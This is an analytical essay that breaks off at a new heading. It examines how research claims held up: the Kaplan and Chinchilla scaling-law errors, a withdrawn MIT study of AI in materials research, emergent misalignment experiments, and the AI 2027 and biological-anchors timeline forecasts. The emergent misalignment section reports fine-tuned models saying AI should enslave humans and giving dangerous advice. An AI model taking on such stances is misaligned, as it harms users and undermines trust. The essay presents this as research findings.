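Training a language model takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A developer with a fixed computing budget who doubles the size of the model must therefore halve the amount of text.

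Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the trade-off with a formula for the loss, L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from having a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many models and fitting the formula to their losses.

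To find the best size for a given budget, replace D with C/(6N):

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger model lowers the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives:

αA/N^α = βB(6N/C)^β

Solving for N gives:

N = G(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

The best model size therefore grows as C^a, and the best amount of text as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and the two should grow at the same rate.

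### Two conflicting recommendations

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimated in January 2020 that the optimal model size grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power of about 0.73. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that exponent at about 0.5. Over a large increase in compute, the two estimates imply very different model sizes.

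| With 100 times the computing power | Model size | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (a = 0.73) | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann (a = 0.5) | 10 times | 10 times |

Kaplan and colleagues' paper influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, or about one per parameter.

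Hoffmann and colleagues, who also worked at DeepMind, tested their own advice by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse than Gopher in only four subjects. Their prediction came true, although comparing two large models could not show exactly how big the best model would have been.

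When Hoffmann and colleagues' paper came out, Kaplan and colleagues' paper had already been cited for two years, so a reader who chose between them by citation count would have chosen the worse advice. Two years of use had not exposed the problem. Companies that trained a giant model could see that it beat its smaller predecessors, but they had not tested the advice against the alternative, because they had no smaller model trained with the same amount of compute.

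Researchers still cite Kaplan and colleagues' paper as part of the field's history. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the 0.73 exponent as the rationale for large models such as GPT-3.

### Why the first exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the problem was the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their models, so models that trained on less text never reached the low rates at the end of the schedule.

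Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They trained on two collections of web text, starting with settings close to those of Kaplan and colleagues and correcting them one at a time. Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate.

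| Settings | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Growth in model size with 100 times the computing power (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 | 47 times |
| Count the last layer's computing cost | 0.699 | 0.706 | 26 times |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 16 times |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 14 times |
| Tune other training settings by model size | 0.518 | 0.497 | 10 times |

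The schedule made little difference, so Hoffmann and colleagues had corrected the exponent but misdiagnosed the error.

The largest change came from counting the last layer, which turns a model's internal calculations into a score for every possible next token. Leaving it out understates the computing power used by the largest models in the experiment by about 10% and by the smallest by about 90%. If the best model size really grows 10 times when computing power grows 100 times, the exponent is 0.5. A count that misses 90% of the small model's size and computing power, but none of the large one's, makes size appear to grow 100 times and computing power 1,000 times, which gives an exponent of about 0.67.

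Warmup is an opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was as long as the ideal training run for some of the small ones. Those models needed extra text to complete the warmup, which made it look as if larger models needed little more text than small ones. The small models also learned from so much text at each step that their training runs had room for only a few hundred steps.

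Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion about parameter counting, almost entirely by calculation. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, excluded the embeddings (the parameters that represent each token as a list of numbers), and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. This gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the embeddings because the fitted curves looked cleaner without them.

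Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to parameter counting, while Porian and colleagues find that warmup and tuning also contributed substantially. The two explanations differ partly because they address different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues found a raw exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the amount of text used at each training step. Pearce and Song explained only the adjusted figure.

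Porian and colleagues also came close to both of Kaplan and colleagues' figures when they used similar settings, so the original result replicates. It failed as advice for much larger models because the exponent partly reflected how the small models were trained and how their compute was counted. Faithfully repeating the experiment in 2020 would have confirmed the exponent without revealing this problem. After the original paper, a better recommendation took just over two years to appear, and an explanation of why the two differed took more than four.

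### The faulty fit in the Chinchilla paper

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways. They picked the best model at each point along their training curves, compared models of different sizes at fixed budgets, and fitted the loss formula to all their runs. The table lists these estimates and two later ones.

| Estimate | Exponent | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, training curves | 0.50 | 0.014 |
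| Hoffmann, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.072 |
| Hoffmann, fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| Besiroglu, fitted formula | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Sun and Xiao, fitted formula | 0.50 | 0.045 |

Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for their fitted formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so one 50 times narrower needs 2,500 times as many. The interval also did not overlap with the one from the training curves, 0.488 to 0.502. Any reader could have noticed both problems in one published table, but neither was corrected for two years.

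Hoffmann and colleagues had not released their data, so Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a figure. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest. Their fit implied about 20 tokens per parameter, which is consistent with how DeepMind had trained Chinchilla, while the published fit implied about 70.

The original research team confirmed the cause. Their fitting program had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made the error value so small that the program stopped before it found the best fit. It also stopped too early when they refitted the formula to random resamples of the data to calculate the interval. The estimates barely moved from their starting points, so they looked extremely precise.

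Rounding introduced a further error. The paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its source files gives 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, using the rounded value raises the predicted penalty for too little text by about 13%.

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their fitted formula favoured smaller models than their other methods did. They attributed this to a slight curve in the data and to how the fit treated runs that used less compute. The explanation was reasonable enough that a reviewer could easily have accepted it, but asking for the data and rerunning the fit would have been a better check.

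The faulty fit would have wasted much less computing power than the earlier advice did. At Gopher's budget, the faulty fit recommends about 40 billion parameters, while the refitted formula recommends about 72 billion. If the refitted formula is right, training the smaller model would have wasted about 11% of the computing power. By the same calculation, training Gopher wasted about half. Loss changes slowly near the best model size, so a moderate error in size raises it only slightly.

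### How much error the headline can absorb

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another discrepancy, between the parameter counts that Hoffmann and colleagues listed for their 50 models and the counts implied by the models' designs. The differences averaged 7.4% and reached 15.2%. Refitting the formula with either set of counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

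Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see what would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes A and the recommended number of tokens per parameter, but barely affects the exponent. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters affects the exponent more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. When they shifted every count by up to 40 million, almost the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at 0.366, a therefore ranged from about 0.65 down to 0.43. Subtracting parameters, the mistake Kaplan and colleagues had made, pushed a up.

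The 2024 replication by Besiroglu and colleagues read each loss from a colour scale, which limited its accuracy to about 0.01. In June 2026, Sun and Xiao, in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, recovered 115 runs from a different figure in the original paper, where the height of each point gives the loss. They read the coordinates directly from the file's drawing instructions. Their interval was 0.045 wide, so imprecise reading did not cause the replication's wider interval.

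Sun and Xiao suggest a different cause for the narrow interval. They reproduced it by starting the fit to each resample from the full-data estimate. The original authors' account is better evidence of what went wrong because they could inspect their own code. In both accounts, the estimates stay too close to their starting values.

Both reanalyses are reproductions, so any fault in DeepMind's training runs would affect them too. Porian and colleagues trained new models on other text, so their experiments provide more independent support for the exponent, but their largest model had only 901 million parameters.

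### Errors in later work

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a bias in the fixed-budget method, which Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and others had adopted. The method plots loss against the logarithm of model size for one compute budget, fits a parabola, and takes its lowest point as the best size. But the true curve is symmetrical only if α and β are equal. Otherwise the parabola's lowest point is slightly off, even with perfect data. The error grows if the tested model sizes are not centred on the best one.

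Czech and colleagues applied the fixed-budget method to published data from Meta's Llama 3. The resulting estimate of how much training text to use was about 60% higher than the estimate from fitting the whole formula. Following the higher estimate at the budget of the largest Llama 3 model would waste 6.5% of the computing power, or about $1.4 million. With data recovered from the Chinchilla paper, the estimated waste at Chinchilla's budget was 37.9%, falling to 12.5% after they removed unsuitable runs. The method had been popular for four years, and Czech and colleagues knew of no earlier detailed study of these weaknesses.

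Some researchers also used Hoffmann and colleagues' recommended ratio of 20 tokens per parameter for every model in their scaling experiments, when they should have varied the ratio as Hoffmann and colleagues did. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, point out that the ratio is advice for training one model. If every model in an experiment has that ratio, the penalties for limited model size and limited training text rise and fall together, and researchers can hardly separate them.

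For example, suppose α and β are both 0.3. A formula with A = 400 and B = 983 gives the same losses at 20 tokens per parameter as one with A = 500 and B = 737. But the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter under the first and about four under the second. Kricheli and colleagues examined 24 published experiments, and 13 did not vary the ratio enough to pass their test. Most of the 13 failed by a modest margin. Hoffmann and colleagues' own experiment, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily.

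The main recommendation, that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, has therefore survived several errors in the paper that made it famous, much as Adam worked despite a faulty proof. The exact ratio is less certain, which matters for forecasts that depend on it. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates for training runs of 10^26 operations or more are compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Many developers also now train small and medium-sized models on far more text than the formula calls for, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained.

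### The study of AI in materials research

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described an experiment in which an unnamed American company had supposedly given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for designing materials, in randomly ordered stages. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product innovation rose by 17%. It also reported that the best scientists gained the most and that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

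Two leading MIT economists, David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, praised the paper in the *Wall Street Journal*. It went under review at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a top economics journal. Other researchers began to cite it as rare evidence of how AI affects real scientific work.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised questions about the study with Acemoglu and Autor, who alerted MIT. On 16 May, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv and from consideration at the journal, and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university. Citing student privacy, MIT did not publish its findings, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what was wrong.

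Readers could not have learned from the citations during those six months that anything was wrong with the paper. Nobody who cited it could rerun the analysis, because the data were private and the company was anonymous. Researchers would have cited a real experiment with the same results just as eagerly, so the likelihood ratio of each citation was close to 1. Praise from Acemoglu and Autor was only slightly better evidence about the data. They were well placed to judge the design and the economic reasoning, both of which made sense if the data were real. The person who raised concerns knew about materials, which fits the jury models' prediction that a competent outsider adds more than another insider.

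This correction came faster than the one to the scaling laws, but works from before May 2025 still present the 44% figure without a warning. Authors who look up the paper now should learn about the problem, because arXiv marks it as withdrawn. The withdrawal removes one piece of evidence that AI affects materials research, but it does not show that AI has no effect.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues released *Emergent Misalignment*, which reported that training a model to do one narrow bad thing could make it behave badly in general. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised dictators or gave dangerous advice.

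The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that said it was for a computer security class, and that model did not become malicious. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

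The result spread quickly among safety researchers. Experts surveyed before its release had not expected it, so a reader in March 2025 had reason to be careful. But unlike the materials study, this one was easy to check, because Betley and colleagues published their training data and code, and anyone could repeat the experiment on a freely available model at little cost.

Two other teams reported confirmations in June, four months after the paper appeared. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Edward Turner (not the Turner who wrote the power-seeking theorems), Anna Soligo and colleagues, used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports as training data instead of code. Up to 40% of their models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models from three developers, including one with only half a billion parameters. Researchers at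 OpenAI found it with several kinds of bad advice and also after reinforcement learning. These studies changed the data, the models and the training method, so they are stronger evidence than exact repetitions would have been. *Nature* published a version of the original paper in January 2026, after the most useful evidence about its soundness had become public.

The follow-up work also found limits. The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions, and Betley and colleagues' larger set, fixed in advance, gave about 6%. Flawed code had a weaker effect on the open model they tested, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. The OpenAI team reversed the change with a few hundred good examples. In later experiments, a training instruction that explicitly asked for the bad behaviour mostly prevented it from spreading, much as the explanation about the security class did.

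Most of these experiments measured models' answers to questions. They strongly support the claim that narrow training can have broad effects, but are weaker evidence about how often such a model would cause harm when acting on its own. By the summer of 2025, the few citing papers that had trained new models were much more informative than the total number of citations.

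## Timeline models behind AI 2027 and the biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report and the scenario *AI 2027* are two of the best-known forecasts of when AI will transform the world. Cotra's model pointed to about 2050, while the scenario is set mostly in 2027. No journal reviewed either, but both come with explicit models, so readers can check the reasoning before the predicted dates.

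### From brains to a date

Cotra released *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* as a draft in 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on AI safety. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The model starts with how much computation it would take to train such a system using 2020 methods. Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. A billion seconds (about 32 years) at that rate comes to 10^24 operations, Cotra's lowest anchor. The highest, about 10^41, is an estimate of all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution.

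Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three anchors between these extremes. All three are based on a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and use a scaling law to estimate how much training it needs. They differ in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well, which ranges from seconds to years, and training takes more computation when that time is longer. Cotra gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 10% to the evolution anchor, and 10% to an anchor that uses the size of the human genome. She left the last 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were too low.

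Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of US GDP. The median date at which a developer could afford the required computation was about 2050. More aggressive inputs gave about 2040, and more conservative inputs gave about 2080.

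Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relied on the biological anchors report in a widely read series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. His endorsement showed that the report mattered to a major funder, but it was weaker evidence that the report was sound, because Open Philanthropy had produced it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, objected in 2021 that the amount of computation a brain uses is weak evidence of how much a machine needs, because the two use computation so differently. Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected computers to match the brain by about 2010. The anchors also span 17 orders of magnitude, so the median depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra set by judgement.

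### How the inputs have moved

So far, the growth rates have been a bigger problem than the anchors. After 2025, Cotra's assumptions add up to about 1.3 doublings a year in the effective computation of the largest training run, with 0.5 from spending, 0.4 from cheaper hardware and the rest from better algorithms. But Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, which is at least two doublings. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given language-modelling performance about every eight months, which adds another 1.5 doublings a year.

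Suppose the largest training run of 2025 fell short of the requirement by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. Closing the gap would take 18 years at 1.3 doublings a year, but less than seven at 3.5. Spending cannot grow this fast forever, but Cotra's date could still be more than ten years too late even if her anchors were exactly right.

Cotra's own dates have moved in the same direction. In 2022 Cotra brought the median forward to about 2040, partly because AI that automates AI research might be enough to bring about the other advances. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Cotra's mid-January forecast of the longest software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

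*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, November 2026) argued that Anthropic had probably passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI to roughly double the company's rate of progress. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, which is much earlier than 2050. This is a calculation, not Cotra's forecast.

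### METR's time-horizon measure

The timelines model behind AI 2027 starts from a measurement of AI systems instead of brains. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, described the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each system's success rate against the time people needed. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months.

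A system with an hour-long horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person an hour. METR's tasks are well specified and a program can usually score them, but much real work is not well specified and can't be scored by a program. A set of writing or design tasks could give a very different horizon. The people METR timed were also often new to the tasks. Experts who knew the code would have been faster, which would make the measured horizon shorter. These objections are more about what a horizon means than whether horizons are growing, but they matter a great deal to a forecast that depends on which horizon corresponds to replacing a programmer.

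METR revised the measure in 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* now estimates growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from 3.3-fold under the old estimate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted rival curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason at length before answering.

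The measure is also nearing its upper limit, because long tasks are expensive to create and to time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* warned that a horizon of 12 hours was already close to the maximum METR could measure. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR cautioned that measurements at that level are noisy.

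### The AI 2027 model and its curve

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month story released on 3 April 2025. As *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research. Superintelligence follows, and humanity's survival depends on how governments respond. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

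One of the research supplements to AI 2027, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning a system that can do an AI researcher's coding about 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolates METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes to a threshold, which Jurkovic set at a month and a half of work and Lifland at ten years.

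Both forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T, the next takes 0.9T, then 0.81T, and so on. The time for k doublings is the sum of this series:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9^k)

If the first doubling of the horizon takes time T and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 10T. The central estimate of T was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

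The table shows how long the curve takes to reach Jurkovic's threshold from different starting horizons, counting a month as 167 working hours. The last column uses a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Months, each doubling 10% faster | Months, steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10.0 | 29 | 45 |
| 15 seconds | 15.9 | 37 | 71 |
| 15 milliseconds | 25.8 | 42 | 116 |
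| 15 nanoseconds | 45.8 | 45 | 206 |

In the AI 2027 timelines model, assuming that the AI of 2025 was sixty billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by only 15 months. The threshold for a superhuman coder also has little effect on the date. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it less than eight months later.

The full simulation is less extreme because it also includes other curves and draws its inputs at random. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the program to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast should depend on how good AI already is, so a most likely date that stays in 2026 after such a change is a sign that something is wrong with the model.

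### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. It described the curve's insensitivity to its starting point and argued that the curve had little support. The supplement had noted that AI companies used to hold finished models back for months and now released them quickly, and counted this as evidence that progress was accelerating. But titotal pointed out that this is evidence against acceleration, because if early models were ready long before their release, the gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower.

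The alternative "exponential" curve also accelerated, because the model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. titotal applied this assumption to past years and found that it implied progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was only 3% to 30%.

The second method, which the authors preferred, began by predicting when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The supplement displayed a curve fitted to past scores, but the program instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand. The curve gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called the presentation a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' dates in one of the supplement's tables, but still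 thought it misleading.

A graph that members of the team had shared as the forecast's prediction did not come from the model. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other only a few months. This is probably the most important criticism, because it applies to any forecast that extends so few points so far.

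Most of these faults are in the inference from evidence to conclusion, and some are in the description of what the program did. Running the program would have reproduced its dates without revealing that they came from the curve's shape.

### What the authors conceded and defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the shared graph did not represent the model and dropped the argument about release delays. They also accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. Lifland had already produced an updated version of the model, with medians of 2029 and 2030 and still a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

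The AI 2027 forecasters kept the idea of accelerating growth. They argued that an AI that can manage a 100-year project probably needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, so doublings in task length should eventually get easier. The argument is plausible for very long tasks, but it gives little reason to expect the effect for 15-minute tasks or to set its size at 10%.

*Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also defends publishing an imperfect model. It argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that modelling and vibes together are better than vibes alone. It compares the project to war games about Taiwan, which can prepare people for a conflict without predicting its course. titotal prefers plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and objects to people making life decisions based on the forecast.

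The best evidence for the team's side is the critique itself, because titotal could find the faults only after the team had published its assumptions and code. A hunch can't be tested by running it back to 2022. But a model can also make a hunch look like a measurement, and Lifland later acknowledged that the supplement lacked a prominent statement of how much it relied on intuitive choices. Publishing the model was useful, but a warning at the top would have served readers better.

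### What the reviewers had read

AI 2027 had a great deal of peer approval before its release. The team says hundreds of people reviewed the text, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists. A contributor said the round of feedback was the most intense they had seen on any large writing project.

Almost none of this feedback concerned the timelines model. According to Lifland, the model received about 5% of the effort that went into the scenario, and hardly any of the reviewers who were sent it seem to have looked at it. The team did ask forecasters from the company FutureSearch to review the timelines, but mainly wanted their estimates of the inputs. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found. The long list of reviewers is therefore weak evidence that the model was sound.

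The FutureSearch forecasters disagreed with the date. Their median for superhuman coders was 2032, and FutureSearch recalls that they expected a later date because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. They judged the output reasonably but did not notice the faults in the curve.

Kokotajlo explained that the team chose 2027 for the story, before the model was finished, because it was his median when they began writing. He had based that median on general arguments and a crude early version of the second method. Later modelling helped move it to 2028, but rewriting the story would have taken too long. In a note added to the website in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been the most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

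### Revisions from December 2025

The team, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced the model at the end of 2025 with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI in the meantime. News reports treated this as a retreat from 2027. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained of substantial errors in the coverage, which had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one.

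The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

In August the AI Futures Project acknowledged that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including that no particular horizon clearly corresponds to an automated coder. It added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version assumes uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift would be 2 in August 2026, that the doubling time would be five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings,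 or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

Unlike the old curve, the new one depends on its starting point. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives 44 months. But nobody knows the uplift well. METR's controlled study suggested 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April.

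Methods using time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement justifies only a modest increase, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The largest revision came in November, after METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI (roughly 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman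 AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would do better with no human researchers than the best human researchers would do without AI.

That is a big change to base mainly on one estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution is only about 1.3-fold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

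### The scenario's record up to December 2026

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the story. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. By August the pace estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The table gives some individual predictions.

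| Prediction in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI agents reach certain benchmark scores by August 2025 | They did so about a month late |
| AI automates much of coding in early 2026 | Broadly correct |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months |
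| The leading AI company can withstand criminal hackers and insiders | Not achieved, in the authors' view |
| AI becomes much more prominent in public opinion | No movement in the survey chosen to measure it |
| A superhuman coder arrives in early 2027 | Not yet due |

Outside checks broadly agree with the authors' own assessment. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 were accurate but came true slightly late, in September. A month's delay on a prediction made five months ahead means progress ran at about 80% of the predicted pace, which fits the authors' range. *AI 2027 Tracker*, which has no ties to the authors, publishes the evidence for and against each prediction, so readers can dispute its verdicts.

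AI 2027's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research scored badly at first, partly because the authors had overestimated the initial speed-up. The AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. By November 2026, an estimated 1.7-fold speed-up put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

AI 2027 has a good record for such a detailed forecast, and its predictions have been more accurate about technology than about politics. But its most dramatic claims concern 2027 and later, and the early predictions were the easiest because the team made them only months in advance.

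### Accurate forecasts from unsound models

The time-horizon curve itself has predicted short-run progress well. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the 50% horizon grew from about one hour to about 16 hours, or four doublings in under 14 months. That growth would have taken 28 months on METR's original trend and 18 months with steady doubling every 4.5 months. On the curve that titotal criticised, it would have taken 15.5 months, which is the closest of the three even though the objections to that curve were correct.

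The criticised curve's success is only weak evidence for its shape, because a steady doubling time of three and a half months fits just as well. The two diverge later. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, six more doublings would take 21 months at the steady rate but less than 14 on the criticised curve, where the horizon would become infinite within 30 months.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects to need ten more doublings of three months each, when the truth is six doublings of five months each. The forecast of 30 months is exactly right, although both inputs are badly wrong. Nobody could detect the errors from the date alone, but a second forecast that used only one of the inputs would probably be wrong.

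The AI Futures Project's revisions show the reverse. Lifland considered the newer model much better tested than the 2025 one, and it avoided some of the faults that titotal had found. But it gave dates that were years later, and soon afterwards new evidence led the forecasters to return to 2027. If AI research does become fully automated in 2027, the 2025 model will have given the better date. That would be some evidence for Kokotajlo's judgement, since he had chosen 2027 before that model was finished. It would be almost no evidence for the model itself, because its curve gives nearly the same date for an AI sixty billion times worse.

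## Expert judgement scored against outcomes

A reviewer who praises a paper rarely has to say how likely it is to be right, and loses little if it turns out to be wrong. In some research projects, experts state probabilities in private or bet money on outcomes, and the organisers compare these forecasts with what happens. Such judgements could track correctness better than public approval does, even if the same people give both.

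### Betting on replications

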